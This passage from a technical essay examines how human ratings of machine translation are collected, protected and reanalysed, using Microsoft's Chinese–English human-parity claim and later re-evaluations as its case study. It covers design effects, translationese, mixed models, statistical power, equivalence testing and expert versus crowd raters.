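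Protecting raters while keeping their scores linked is harder for small languages. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (Küpers, 2026) describes a planned test for Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two written forms of a language cluster spoken in Namibia and Angola. The project names its two translators and credits them as dataset authors, so any score for a reference translation is also a score for a named person's work. About 40 volunteers help with reviewing and human evaluation. If the project released their scores with their home regions and occupations, the volunteers could probably identify one another.

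Naming raters in the acknowledgements leaves a small pool of candidates even in a large language. For example, it would narrow the search from all Russian translators to 13 people. If all 13 disliked a client's system, the client would know each one's opinion without decoding anything. The developer can let raters choose between public credit and privacy, but should explain that being credited weakens their privacy.

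When background details matter and the pool of raters is small, the developer can publish the coded scores and restrict access to the background file. Critics then need permission to see it. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022), for instance, makes its raters' annotations available from one of its authors "upon reasonable request". An archive or university with written criteria would be a better gatekeeper than the developer whose claim is in dispute. Users can sign a promise not to identify anyone, but the EDPB regards contracts only as a supplement to technical protection. It also expects AI agents to make re-identification easier, so a decision to publish should leave some margin for safety.

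### Consent, ethics review and vendors

Developers have to explain the release before raters start. In the Spanish bank case, the Court held that the agency's duty to inform people applied when it collected their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them later. The case arose under the EU institutions' own data-protection rules, but the EDPB applies the same reasoning to the GDPR. A notice to raters might read:

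> We will publish a file containing every score you give and how long you took, under a random code. Anyone will be able to download and reuse it. We will not publish your name or platform ID, but somebody who knows you took part might work out which scores are yours. You can withdraw your scores until 1 March. After that we will delete the list that connects you to your code, and we cannot recall copies that others have made.

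The deadline is a compromise. The developer needs the key to remove a person's scores or link them to a later campaign, but the data remain personal in its hands until it deletes the key. Outsiders also can't reproduce a result after raters withdraw scores that went into it, so the developer should close the withdrawal period before calculating the headline figure, or report the figure again without those raters.

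US rules require most research with human subjects to go through an ethics board. Shmueli and colleagues stress that researchers cannot exempt themselves, and that collecting worker IDs is enough to require an initial review. Yet of 703 papers that used crowdworkers at three leading language-technology conferences from 2015 to 2020, only 14 mentioned a review or exemption. The rules generally don't cover industry research, so a company may not have to ask a board, but it can still have someone outside the project review the notice and the planned files.

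Hiring raters through a vendor doesn't remove the developer's responsibility. Under the EDPB's draft, if a vendor handles data on the developer's behalf, the data are personal for the vendor whenever they are personal for the developer. A developer that receives only codes may also be able to obtain the names by asking. The contract should require the vendor to:

- tell raters about the publication and record their agreement;
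- give each person one random code for the whole project and never reuse it for another client;
- supply the agreed qualification bands without names or CVs;
- delete the key on a stated date, while keeping separately whatever payroll records the law requires.

The contract should also set the raters' pay, and the release should state it. Shmueli and colleagues found that only 17% of the 703 papers discussed payment. Popov and colleagues write that their raters received average professional pay, but don't give the amount. Publishing an hourly rate for the whole group identifies nobody, though publishing individual earnings could reveal who did the most work. Outsiders also need to know whether the developer paid by the hour or per judgment, since paying per judgment rewards speed.

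## Recomputing the result from the released scores

If the released raw scores include rater and segment IDs, outsiders can redo a developer's analysis without hiring raters. They should reproduce the published table first. Otherwise, if a later step gives a surprising result, they can't tell whether it comes from the data or from a mistake in loading the files.

### Reproducing the published table

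For Microsoft's headline result, this takes four steps:

1. Load either the three passes over Subset-1 or the combined file, but not both.
2. Use each rater's mean and standard deviation to turn their raw scores into z-scores.
3. Average the z-scores for each segment, then average the segments for each system.
4. Run the rank-sum test on every pair of systems and group the systems into clusters.

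Graham and colleagues recomputed Microsoft's averages from the released scores. Every average score was within 0.2 points of the published one, and every mean z-score was within 0.007. They had already removed the repeated judgments, which probably accounts for the small differences. Combo-6 still scored 69.0 and Reference-HT 68.5. Microsoft had calculated the averages correctly, so critics had to look at what went into them and how much could be concluded from them.

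### Counting segments instead of judgments

The next step is to remove the repeated judgments, marked CHK, because they count some opinions twice. This leaves about 1,629 judgments per system.

Graham and colleagues then counted the distinct segments and found only 181, each judged nine times. They recommend reporting both the number of distinct segments, *n*, and the number of judgments, *N*. WMT uses *n* as its sample size, and a typical WMT evaluation covers about 1,500 segments. Hassan and colleagues followed WMT's method in most respects but reported *N* as *n*, writing "n ≥ 1,827". A reader who knew WMT's convention would have thought the sample was ten times its actual size.

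Nine judgments of one sentence provide a lot of information about that sentence but none about how the system handles other sentences. Hassan and colleagues also report "near complete annotator overlap" across the three passes, with the same assignment of raters to segments each time, so most translations were scored by about three people, three times each. The researchers had allowed this overlap but not required it. They attributed it to timing, because crowd workers were easier to attract when they could earn more by taking part in several campaigns. The study set out partly to test whether different raters would reach the same conclusion, but the three passes mainly show that the same raters would reach it again.

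An average of nine repeated judgments is more reliable than a single score, although Graham, Federmann and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Human-Parity in Machine Translation on the Segment Level*, require at least 15 before they trust the score of an individual translation. Having only one score per item also limits what outsiders can do later. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) compares one rater's scores with other people's scores for the same item, so it had to exclude many WMT datasets because they contain only one rating per item.

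### What nine judgments of a segment are worth

Statisticians use the design effect to work out how much information repeated judgments add. Suppose that a system's scores have variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two scores for the same segment have correlation $r$. If $m$ raters score a segment, the variance of their total is $m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2$. The first term comes from the individual scores and the second from the correlation between each pair. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the segment's average:

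$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,[1+(m-1)r]$$

If the scores were independent, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing *N* by it gives the number of independent judgments that would carry the same information. With nine judgments per segment and an illustrative correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5, so Microsoft's 1,629 judgments carry as much information as about 326 independent ones.

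| Correlation between scores for the same segment | Design effect | Equivalent independent judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,629 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 905 |
| 0.3 | 3.4 | 479 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 326 |
| 0.8 | 7.4 | 220 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 181 |

Anyone with the segment IDs can estimate the real correlation. It is unlikely to be near zero, because some translations are plainly better than others and the same people scored each one several times.

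Microsoft could have got more information from 1,629 judgments by spreading them over 543 segments, with three judgments each. At a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would have been 2, and the judgments would have been equivalent to about 815 independent ones.

The correction affects the border between Microsoft's first and second clusters. In the recalculated data, Reference-HT leads Reference-PE, the post-edited Google output, by 0.082 in mean z-score. If z-scores have a standard deviation of about 1, the standard error of the difference between two averages of 1,629 independent judgments each is √(2/1,629), or 0.035. The gap is then a significant 2.3 standard errors. With 326 judgments each, the standard error is 0.078 and the gap is only about one standard error.

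The clusters in a later version of the analysis fit this calculation. In *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2020), Graham, Haddow and Koehn place Reference-PE in the top cluster with Reference-HT and Microsoft's three research systems. They recommend using the number of distinct segments as the sample size, which would explain the change.

Combo-6 and Reference-HT are still tied after the correction, but the tie is less informative because a smaller sample is more likely to miss a real difference. The formula somewhat overstates the loss of information for a paired analysis, because comparing two translations of the same sentence can cancel out the difficulty they share.

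### Splitting the segments by original language

About half of Microsoft's sample consisted of forward segments, first written in Chinese. The rest were reverse segments, translated from English news. Graham and colleagues calculated the averages for each group separately:

| Set of translations | Forward (92 segments) | Reverse (89 segments) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-WMT | 61.1 | 63.0 | 1.9 |
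| Reference-HT | 67.1 | 70.0 | 2.9 |
| Reference-PE | 64.1 | 70.3 | 6.2 |
| Combo-5 | 64.8 | 73.2 | 8.4 |
| Combo-4 | 64.3 | 72.8 | 8.5 |
| Combo-6 | 64.3 | 73.8 | 9.5 |
| Online-A (Microsoft Translator) | 50.9 | 61.1 | 10.2 |
| Online-B (Google Translate) | 48.5 | 60.0 | 11.5 |
| Sogou | 56.2 | 68.8 | 12.6 |

Reference-HT scored 2.8 points higher than Combo-6 on forward segments and 3.8 points lower on reverse segments. The two gaps nearly cancel, leaving the half-point difference that Microsoft reported as parity. If these gaps held, the human translation would have scored higher overall in a sample with more than about 58% forward segments.

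The tie between Sogou's system and the original WMT reference also came from averaging two opposite results. In the clusters that Graham and colleagues published in 2020, the reference was significantly better on forward segments and Sogou's system was significantly better on reverse segments.

The likely cause is translationese, the features that distinguish translated text from text first written in the same language. Translators tend to simplify, spell out what the original left implicit and choose conventional phrasing, which should make a translated Chinese sentence easier for a machine to translate. Translating such sentences is also an unusual use of a translation system, since few people need a Chinese translation of an English article turned back into English.

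Toral and colleagues looked for simplification in the test set. They took samples of about 22,270 words from each half and divided the number of different words by the total. The ratio was 13% higher for text first written in Chinese, so its vocabulary was more varied. This is a crude measure of difficulty, and a difference in topics could also affect it.

However, differences in topic can't easily explain the pattern in the scores. If the reverse segments had been about easier subjects, the vendor's translators should have benefited nearly as much as the machines. Instead, Reference-HT gained 2.9 points, while the machine systems gained between 8.4 and 12.6. Reference-PE, which people made by correcting a machine's output, falls in between. Microsoft's researchers trained their systems partly on Chinese text that a machine had translated from English, which may also have helped the systems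 handle Chinese segments translated from English.

For reverse segments, the "reference" in the Reference-WMT row is the original English article. Raters gave it 63.0 and Combo-6's back-translation 73.8. They had to judge how well the English conveyed the meaning of the Chinese, so they presumably marked down the original wherever WMT's translator had departed from it. A system that followed the Chinese closely would have avoided those deductions.

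Reverse segments also raised scores in evaluations other than Microsoft's. Graham and colleagues compared the two kinds of segment in WMT's evaluations from 2017 and 2018. Of 30 systems that translated Chinese into English, 28 scored higher on reverse segments, and the average difference across all 30 was 3.56 points. For other language pairs, the average difference ranged from 1.65 points (Russian to English) to 18.04 (English to Latvian). The systems' rankings changed much less, because most systems gained similar amounts. Reverse segments therefore distort a comparison most when it includes a human translator, who gains little from them. WMT stopped using them in 2019, and Graham and colleagues write that their analysis prompted the decision.

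The split weakens Microsoft's claim more clearly than it shows a human lead. In the 2020 clusters, the three Combo systems are significantly better than Reference-HT on reverse segments. On forward segments, Reference-HT shares a cluster with all three Combo systems, Reference-PE and even the error-prone WMT reference. The forward result would still meet Microsoft's definition of parity.

A simpler count gives the same impression. Graham and colleagues calculated a table of pairwise comparisons from Microsoft's scores. Its percentages match whole numbers of segments out of 92, so it appears to cover only the forward segments. Reference-HT scored higher than Combo-6 on 51 of these and lower on 41. The table's caption swaps which side scored higher, but Reference-HT's 88% against Google, the lowest-scoring system, makes sense only as a share of wins. If the two were equally good and each segment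 were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 51 to 41 would occur about 35% of the time.

### Modelling raters and segments together

Splitting the data leaves fewer segments in each group. Toral and colleagues avoided this by fitting one statistical model to all of Microsoft's judgments of three sets of translations: Reference-HT, Microsoft's system and Google Translate. They divided the scores by 100 to put them on a scale from 0 to 1, and used beta regression, a method designed for values between those limits. A model of this kind has the form:

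$$\ln\frac{\mu_{ij}}{1-\mu_{ij}} = \beta_{t,o} + \gamma\,\ell_i + u_i + v_j$$

Here $\mu_{ij}$ is the expected score when rater $j$ judges a translation of segment $i$. The term $\beta_{t,o}$ depends on who or what produced the translation and on the segment's original language, and $\gamma\,\ell_i$ adjusts for sentence length.

The last two terms are random effects, which are adjustments for individual members of a group, here each segment and each rater. A rater who scores everything low gets a negative $v_j$, so that rater's severity doesn't lower the estimated quality of the translations they scored. A hard sentence gets a negative $u_i$. The method estimates how much these adjustments vary and pulls those based on only a few scores towards zero. All the scores for a segment share the same $u_i$, so nine judgments of one sentence no longer count as nine independent pieces of evidence.

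For segments first written in Chinese, Toral and colleagues found that the human translation scored about 0.05 higher than Microsoft's system, or 5 points on the original scale (p = 0.06). For segments first written in English, Microsoft's system was slightly ahead, but not significantly (p = 0.3). Microsoft's system scored more than 6 points higher on these segments than on Chinese originals, and Google's scored more than 10 points higher, while the human translation gained very little. When the researchers fitted the model to the Chinese originals alone, the human translation's lead became significant (p < 0.05).

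The difference between 0.06 and just under 0.05 is small, and critics could fairly object if the second model were the only evidence. An analyst who tries several models and reports the one that crosses the threshold will too often find differences that aren't real. But the researchers had a theoretical reason to separate the two groups, and the difference runs in the same direction in both models.

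The model makes a single adjustment for each rater, which accounts for harshness but assumes that all raters see the same gap between human and machine translations. If skilled raters see a large gap and others see none, the analyst should also let the gap vary by rater. Any estimate of that variation would be rough, because each campaign had 15 raters and three of the campaigns used mostly the same 15.

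More recent work on AI evaluation also finds that ignoring how individual raters behave makes results look too certain. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compares significance tests that account for each rater's behaviour across items with tests that do not. Accounting for this behaviour produced higher p-values and increased the number of raters needed. For DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100.

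In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) compare simple averages with mixed models, the family that includes the model above. They argue that mixed models can also show how difficult each test item is and where the variation in scores comes from. Users of a translation evaluation could use the difficulty estimates to find the sentences on which a system fails.

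### Checking the power of the test

A tie between two systems is informative only if the test was likely to detect a difference. Graham and colleagues calculated this likelihood for the rank-sum test. Their effect size is the probability that a translation from system A scores lower than one from system B, so 0.5 means no difference and 0.44 means that system A's translation scores lower 44% of the time.

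This selection from their results gives the statistical power at the usual 5% significance level:

| Distinct segments or documents | Effect size 0.40 | Effect size 0.44 | Effect size 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 110 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 165 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| 220 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| 385 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| 1,485 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

Researchers commonly aim for a power of at least 0.8. At an effect size of 0.44, 55 items give a power of 0.19, so the test would miss the difference about four times out of five. Power passes 0.8 only near 385 items. Microsoft's 181 segments fall between the rows for 165 and 220, where the test has roughly an even chance of detecting such a difference. For the 92 forward segments, the chance is between a fifth and a third.

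A standard approximation gives the number of segments needed per system for a power of 0.8:

$$n \approx \frac{7.85}{6\,(p-0.5)^2}$$

Here $p$ is the effect size. At $p = 0.44$, the formula gives 363 segments. At 0.47, which is half as far from 0.5, it gives 1,454, four times as many. So comparing a machine with a person of similar quality requires a much larger test than comparing a good system with a poor one.

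Combo-6 scored higher than Reference-HT on 41 of the 92 forward segments, an effect size of 0.446. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 450 segments, and Microsoft had enough text because the test set contained 1,001 forward segments. The rank-sum test probably needs more than 450, because the count of 41 compares translations of the same sentence and the test ignores that pairing.

An analyst should also be careful about taking the effect size from the data being examined. With 92 segments, a new sample could easily give 0.40 or 0.50 instead of the observed 0.446. It is better to plan the test to detect the smallest difference that would matter to users.

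### Testing for equivalence

Whereas a significance test assumes there is no difference, an equivalence test assumes the difference is at least as large as some margin, and the researchers have to rule that out.

To test for equivalence, outsiders calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check whether all of it lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. The level is 90% because the method consists of two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error. A developer who claims only that its system is at least as good as a person needs only the test that rules out a human lead larger than the margin.

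The following intervals are rough calculations from the recomputed z-scores. They assume a standard deviation of 1 and ignore the pairing of segments. The last two rows also use the illustrative design effect of 5. A positive difference means Combo-6 scored higher than Reference-HT.

| Judgments used | Equivalent independent judgments per system | Difference in mean z-score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
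| All, treated as independent | 1,629 | 0.017 | −0.041 to 0.075 |
| All, with the design effect | 326 | 0.017 | −0.112 to 0.146 |
| Forward only, with the design effect | 166 | −0.143 | −0.324 to 0.038 |

Suppose the margin is 0.08, close to the gap between Microsoft's two human translations. Combo-6 passes the equivalence test if every judgment is treated as independent, but fails if the calculation accounts for repeated judgments of the same segments. With a margin of 0.15, it passes either way. Developers who see the interval first can always pick a margin wide enough to pass, so they have to state and justify the margin before collecting any scores.

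On forward segments, Combo-6 fails with either margin. The interval includes zero, so there is no significant difference, but it also includes a human lead of 0.3, nearly four times the gap between the two human translations. The result is therefore inconclusive, but Microsoft's definition counts every failure to find a difference as parity.

Choosing a different margin cannot fix a problem with the sample. If half the segments are reverse segments, a large enough test could show that the average scores are equivalent on that mixture even if the human translator did better on the forward half.

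### How raters use the scale

All these calculations assume that standardised scores from different raters are comparable. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, tested this with scores that WMT had released from its 2022 evaluation. For six language pairs, WMT had asked every rater to score the same set of about 100 segments, in the same order and context, in addition to their other work. Differences between raters' scores on this calibration set can't come from some raters having been given better translations.

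The raters used the slider in different ways. One person gave every segment a score from 83 to 87. One English-to-Japanese rater never gave a score below 52. Another gave 53 segments a score between 98 and 100, 31 a score between 66 and 69, and 14 a score between 31 and 34, and scored only two segments outside these ranges. These ranges are near the marks on the slider, so this rater was in effect using a scale with a few steps. In earlier years, when WMT put the marks in different places, the scores of such raters clustered around those marks instead.

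Standardisation can correct for a rater who scores high or uses a narrow range. But it only shifts and rescales the scores, so it can't turn three clumps into a smooth spread. For the rater who stayed between 83 and 87, it also turns a one-point movement of the slider, which may be only a few pixels on the screen, into a large difference in z-score.

Raters also often disagreed about which translations were better. Knowles and Lo calculated the correlation between the rankings of each pair of raters. For English to Japanese, the correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.69, with a median of 0.25. The median was 0.14 for English to Chinese, 0.40 for Chinese to English and 0.48 for English to Czech. Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, for example if raters speak different dialects, so excluding everyone who disagrees with the majority could remove useful information.

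The study also found a fault in how WMT standardised some of its scores. For some language pairs, WMT calculated the mean and standard deviation separately for each task instead of for each rater. A rater who gave two translations the same raw score in different tasks could therefore get different z-scores for them. In the worst case, the correlation between a rater's raw scores and z-scores fell to 0.76, whereas standardising all of the rater's scores together would have kept it at 1.

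Knowles and Lo propose using the calibration set to calculate each rater's mean and standard deviation, so that the correction reflects the rater rather than the batch of translations. This requires an anonymous ID that links each rater's tasks. It also costs money, because every rater has to judge the same segments. The median English-to-Chinese rater scored 3,600 segments besides the calibration set, so the calibration set made up less than 3% of the work. For English to Japanese, the median was 800, and the calibration set made up about a ninth of the work.

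## Judging the released translations again with new raters

Recomputing the results can use only the judgments already collected. Microsoft's raters saw one sentence at a time, so the released scores don't reflect whether a sentence contradicted the one before it. If the raters overlooked a mistranslated idiom, the translation kept its high score, and no statistical model can correct that. Outsiders need to collect new ratings to find out whether other raters, or raters who saw more of the text, would have judged differently.

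Because the released translations stay the same, any change in the result has to come from the choice of sentences, the way people judged them or chance. Ideally, outsiders would change one thing at a time, such as the raters, the amount of text they see or the question they answer. The first re-evaluations changed several at once, so the best evidence about the effect of each change comes from comparisons within each experiment.

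### Sentences and whole documents

Läubli and colleagues suspected that Microsoft's raters had found no difference because they lacked context. They sampled 55 documents and two sets of 120 sentences from the 123 test-set articles written by Chinese journalists. For each document or sentence, raters saw Reference-HT and Combo-6 together and chose the better translation or declared a tie.

Four raters judged adequacy by reading the Chinese source text and deciding which of two English translations expressed its meaning better. The fluency raters saw only the translations and decided which was better English. Both groups judged isolated sentences in random order as well as whole documents.

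The raters were professional translators from the online marketplace ProZ, with an average of 13.7 years of experience. They earned an average of US$188.75 each, or about $1,700 for all nine. In each control item, the researchers had shuffled most of the words in one of the two translations. One of the nine raters replaced a fluency rater who did poorly on the control documents. The raters missed 1 of 40 control documents and 5 of 128 control sentences, each time by rating the two translations as tied.

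| Question | Unit | Human better | Tie | Machine better | Human share without ties | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 86 | 19 | 103 | 46% | 0.244 |
| Adequacy | Document | 104 | 22 | 74 | 58% | < 0.05 |
| Fluency | Sentence | 106 | 36 | 66 | 62% | < 0.01 |
| Fluency | Document | 99 | 57 | 44 | 69% | < 0.001 |

The p-values come from a sign test, which leaves out ties and checks whether the remaining judgments differ significantly from an even split. Professional translators compared the two versions directly for adequacy. They preferred the human version in 86 of 189 untied sentence judgments, so there was still no significant difference. When they read whole documents, they preferred it in 104 of 178.

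One six-sentence article shows what raters could miss when they saw only single sentences. It was about an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car", while Combo-6 called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A person who sees only one of these sentences may accept the name, but a reader of Combo-6's full translation cannot tell that the article is about a single app. Combo-6 translated every sentence separately, so it had no way to keep the name consistent. Läubli and colleagues pointed out that systems able to use the whole document might narrow the gap.

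The fluency result surprised them because people generally considered fluency the main strength of neural translation. They suggested that the adequacy raters, mostly native Chinese speakers, may have been more tolerant of English that stayed close to the Chinese wording.

The paper's counts for individual raters make the effect of context look less certain. The sentence totals come from only two raters per question because the researchers excluded four people who had seen some of the same sentences in documents. The two remaining adequacy raters preferred the human version in 46% of untied sentence judgments and 58% of untied document judgments. The table shows the same pattern, but with so few judgments, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time.

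The sample size is also a problem. The 200 document judgments for each question cover only 50 documents, each judged by four people. Graham and colleagues note that Läubli and colleagues, like Microsoft, counted judgments instead of distinct texts. The paper's majority verdicts allow a stricter count, with one vote per document. For adequacy, the human version then wins 25 documents and the machine version 16, with 9 ties, a split that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.2). For fluency, the human version wins 33 to 12, which is still significant. Majority verdicts discard some information, but the human lead is clearly more secure for fluency than for adequacy. Microsoft had asked its raters only about adequacy.

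### Professional translators and other bilinguals

Toral and colleagues kept the sentences in their original order and showed raters the source sentences immediately before and after each one. Five raters ranked translations from Reference-HT, Microsoft's system and Google Translate side by side. Two were professional translators, and the other three were language-technology researchers who spoke both languages but had no translation qualifications. The five raters judged up to 49 documents with 503 sentences, which gave 6,675 pairwise judgments.

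The researchers converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a method that treats each comparison as a match between two players and estimates each player's strength. The scores have no natural unit, so only the gaps between them matter.

| Judgments included | Human | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese originals, all raters | 1.939 | 1.199 | −3.144 |
| Chinese originals, professional translators | 2.247 | 1.197 | −3.461 |
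| Chinese originals, non-experts | 1.324 | 0.940 | −2.268 |
| English originals, all raters | 0.772 | 1.059 | −1.832 |

On text originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.05 higher than Microsoft's system with the professionals and 0.38 higher with the non-experts. Only the professionals' gap was significant. If Toral and colleagues had hired only non-experts, they would have found parity under Microsoft's definition, even with context provided and reverse segments removed.

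Comparing the two professionals with the three non-experts is a better test of expertise than a comparison with Microsoft's crowd workers, because both groups used the same screen and mostly judged the same texts. But the groups also differed in native language, since one professional was a native English speaker and all three non-experts were native Chinese speakers. With so few people in each group, personal habits could also explain some of the difference between them.

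On the 18 documents that all five people judged, the professionals agreed with each other more than the non-experts did, with a kappa of 0.254 compared with 0.130. On all 49 documents, which only two of the non-experts completed, the figures were 0.265 and 0.196. Much of the gap on the 18 documents therefore came from one non-expert.

The two professional translators marked down poor human work too, even though they might be expected to favour their own profession. One sentence in the test set described the makeover of a loft in downtown Los Angeles. Reference-HT reads "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA", which omits the loft. The translation from Microsoft's system reads, in part, "open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover". Both professionals preferred the machine's version, while one of the non-experts rated the two translations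 equally.

Because of errors like this, Toral and colleagues suspected that Microsoft's vendor had hired inexperienced translators or lightly corrected machine output. In 2020, researchers commissioned another human translation to see how much the results depended on the quality of the human translation.

### The dispute among the critics

Graham and colleagues agreed that reverse segments and missing context were problems, but they thought both re-evaluations had new weaknesses. Each had only a few raters, who often disagreed. Both used ranking, which WMT had abandoned, and neither paper discussed statistical power. Läubli and colleagues had rated only 55 documents.

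The objection about power matters more for ties than for significant differences. If there is no difference, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive about 5% of the time, whatever the sample size. Low power is therefore a reason to doubt the tie that Läubli and colleagues found for isolated sentences, and Microsoft's own tie, but it doesn't explain why raters preferred the human translation for whole documents.

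Small studies can still mislead when they find a difference, because a modest gap may reach significance only when chance has exaggerated it. Published gaps therefore tend to be too large. The 5% error rate also assumes independent judgments, so the repeated judgments of 50 documents are a more serious problem for Läubli and colleagues than low power.

Low agreement, like low power, can hide a real gap, because preferences move towards an even split when raters choose partly at random. A bias that all the raters share would be more worrying, for example if they recognised machine translation and disliked it on principle. Agreement would then be high, so kappa wouldn't reveal the problem. A larger and more varied group of raters would give better protection.

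The objection to ranking is weaker, since Toral and colleagues had already pointed out that ranking and direct assessment gave very similar results at WMT in 2016, with a correlation of at least 0.92. Their use of TrueSkill is harder to defend. TrueSkill is designed to rank systems with as few judgments as possible, and Graham and colleagues doubted that its clusters were comparable with the results of a standard significance test.

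### A larger rerun

Graham and colleagues then ran their own evaluation, using direct assessment on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They used only forward segments and showed them in document order, so that raters could consider the context while still scoring every segment. They planned for at least 385 distinct segments, based on their power calculations, and ended up with about 900.

A total of 131 workers made 13,214 assessments. The researchers used only the half that came from people who passed the quality checks.

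| Set of translations | Mean score, segments in context | Distinct segments | Mean score, whole documents | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-HT | 80.3 | 902 | 78.9 | 114 |
| Reference-PE | 76.6 | 904 | 77.5 | 107 |
| Combo-6 | 76.5 | 863 | 76.0 | 106 |

On segments, Reference-HT scored significantly higher than both Combo-6 and Reference-PE, the post-edited Google output. On whole documents, the order was the same but no difference was significant. Under Microsoft's definition, the document result would count as parity and the segment result as a win for the human translation. Graham and colleagues included the document ratings to demonstrate the danger of one evaluation supporting both conclusions.

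The human lead of 3.8 points in the rerun is close to the 2.8 points in Microsoft's own forward segments. In z-scores, the lead was smaller in the rerun (0.107) than in Microsoft's data (0.143), so it probably became significant mainly because the number of segments rose from 92 to about 900. A developer therefore doesn't necessarily need professional translators to detect a human lead. Crowd workers may be enough if they score enough forward segments and the developer checks their work. The rerun can't show how much context contributed, since nobody scored the same segments without it.

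Graham and colleagues concluded that their results refuted the claim only for the system Microsoft had tested, on news from WMT's 2017 test set. The results did not show that machine translation in general had failed to reach human performance. The study covered one system in one translation direction, and developers were already entering stronger systems at WMT.

### The claims of 2019

The official evaluation at WMT 2019 ranked a Facebook system above the human translation for English to German and level with it for English to Russian. Several systems tied with the human translation for German to English. WMT had removed reverse segments by then and showed sentences in document order, but raters saw only one sentence at a time and couldn't look ahead. Crowd workers supplied about two-thirds of the judgments, and machine translation researchers the rest.

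For *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral (2020) had 14 people compare the Facebook system's translations with the human ones again. Eight were translators, and six were native speakers of the target language with advanced knowledge of the source language. They judged the first 20 documents of each test set, about 300 sentences, with the neighbouring source sentences on screen and the whole source document in a separate file.

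| Direction and human translation | WMT 2019 result | Translators: human wins among untied judgments | Non-translators: human wins among untied judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Machine better | 222 of 432 (no significant difference) | 332 of 715 (no significant difference) |
| English to Russian | Tie | 499 of 905 (human better) | 275 of 491 (human better) |
| German to English, competing translation | Tie | 325 of 544 (human better) | 59 of 268 (machine better) |
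| German to English, WMT's reference | Not tested | 255 of 529 (no significant difference) | 69 of 255 (machine better) |

Toral rejected the claim for Russian and the claim of superhuman performance for German, but accepted parity for English to German. That last verdict has the same weakness as Microsoft's, because the result is compatible with a small lead for either side. The translators preferred the human version in 51% of untied judgments, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 56% even if every judgment is treated as independent.

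For German to English, WMT had two human translations. Its raters used one as the reference and scored the other, along with the machine output, by comparing each with that reference. The machine output resembled the reference much more closely, with a BLEU score of 35.9 against 21.9 for the second human translation, so raters may have marked the second translation down for choosing different words. Toral's two translators judged against the German source text instead, and they preferred the second translation to both the machine output and the reference.

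The only non-translator for this direction disagreed and preferred the machine to both human translations. One person can't represent all bilingual readers, but the disagreement raises the question, which Toral left open, of whose judgment should count. Most people who use machine translation are not translators. If they can't see a difference that a professional sees, a developer could argue that the system is as good as a person for their purposes. The developer should then limit the claim to those purposes, because a company translating a contract may care more about the professional's verdict.

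Toral also asked which human translators a system should be compared with. A chess program had to beat the world champion before people called it superhuman, but a translation system is called superhuman for beating whichever translator the organisers hired.

In a questionnaire after the evaluation, translators unexpectedly said they consulted the neighbouring sentences less often than non-translators, and they rarely opened the full document. Toral thought they felt more confident without the context. People with less experience may also have needed more help to understand a sentence. Either way, an evaluator who provides context should record whether raters use it.

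### The same scale with different raters

In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues, all at Google, came closer to changing one design choice at a time. They had crowd workers and professional translators score translations from WMT's 2020 evaluation on the same scale from 0 to 6, with the whole document available. A second group of professionals marked individual errors instead.

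The error method was a version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which raters highlight each error and give it a category and a severity. A major error normally adds 5 points and a minor one adds 1, but a minor punctuation error adds only 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse adds 25. The score is the average number of points per segment, so lower is better. Unlike a slider, this method makes raters justify a low opinion of a translation.

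For Chinese to English, the evaluation included 2,000 segments, eight machine systems and two human translations:

| Raters and method | Human translation A | Human translation B | Best machine system |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT crowd workers, standardised score | Not scored | −0.029 (9th of 9) | 0.102 |
| Crowd workers, 0–6 | 5.09 (2nd of 10) | 5.03 (7th) | 5.11 |
| Professionals, 0–6 | 4.34 (1st) | 4.29 (2nd) | 4.03 |
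| Professionals, error points | 3.43 (1st) | 3.62 (2nd) | 5.03 |

Translation B came last in WMT's evaluation, but the professionals ranked it second. The two middle rows show the effect of the raters most directly because they share the same scale and translations. Crowd workers gave all ten sets nearly equal scores, with a machine system slightly ahead, while the professionals put both human translations at the top. The professionals also gave three ratings per segment and the crowd workers only one, which would make the professionals' averages more precise but can't easily explain why the order changed. Switching from the 0–6 scale to error marking kept the human translations in first and second place and made their lead clearer.

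The results for English to German were similar. One of the three human translations was a paraphrase, whose writers had changed the wording of an existing translation as much as possible. WMT's raters put it last of ten, but the professionals put it third, behind the other two human translations and ahead of every machine. Freitag and colleagues concluded that less expert raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source. Such raters may therefore mark down people's good but free translations, and will favour machines that stay close to the original.

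Freitag and colleagues also found that many automatic metrics agreed with the professionals' MQM ranking better than WMT's human scores did. So a developer who replaces a metric with cheap human judgments doesn't necessarily get a better measurement. They released their annotations, which cover more than 100,000 translated segments, so outsiders can test other penalties for major and minor errors without hiring raters.

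### Where the parity question stands in 2026

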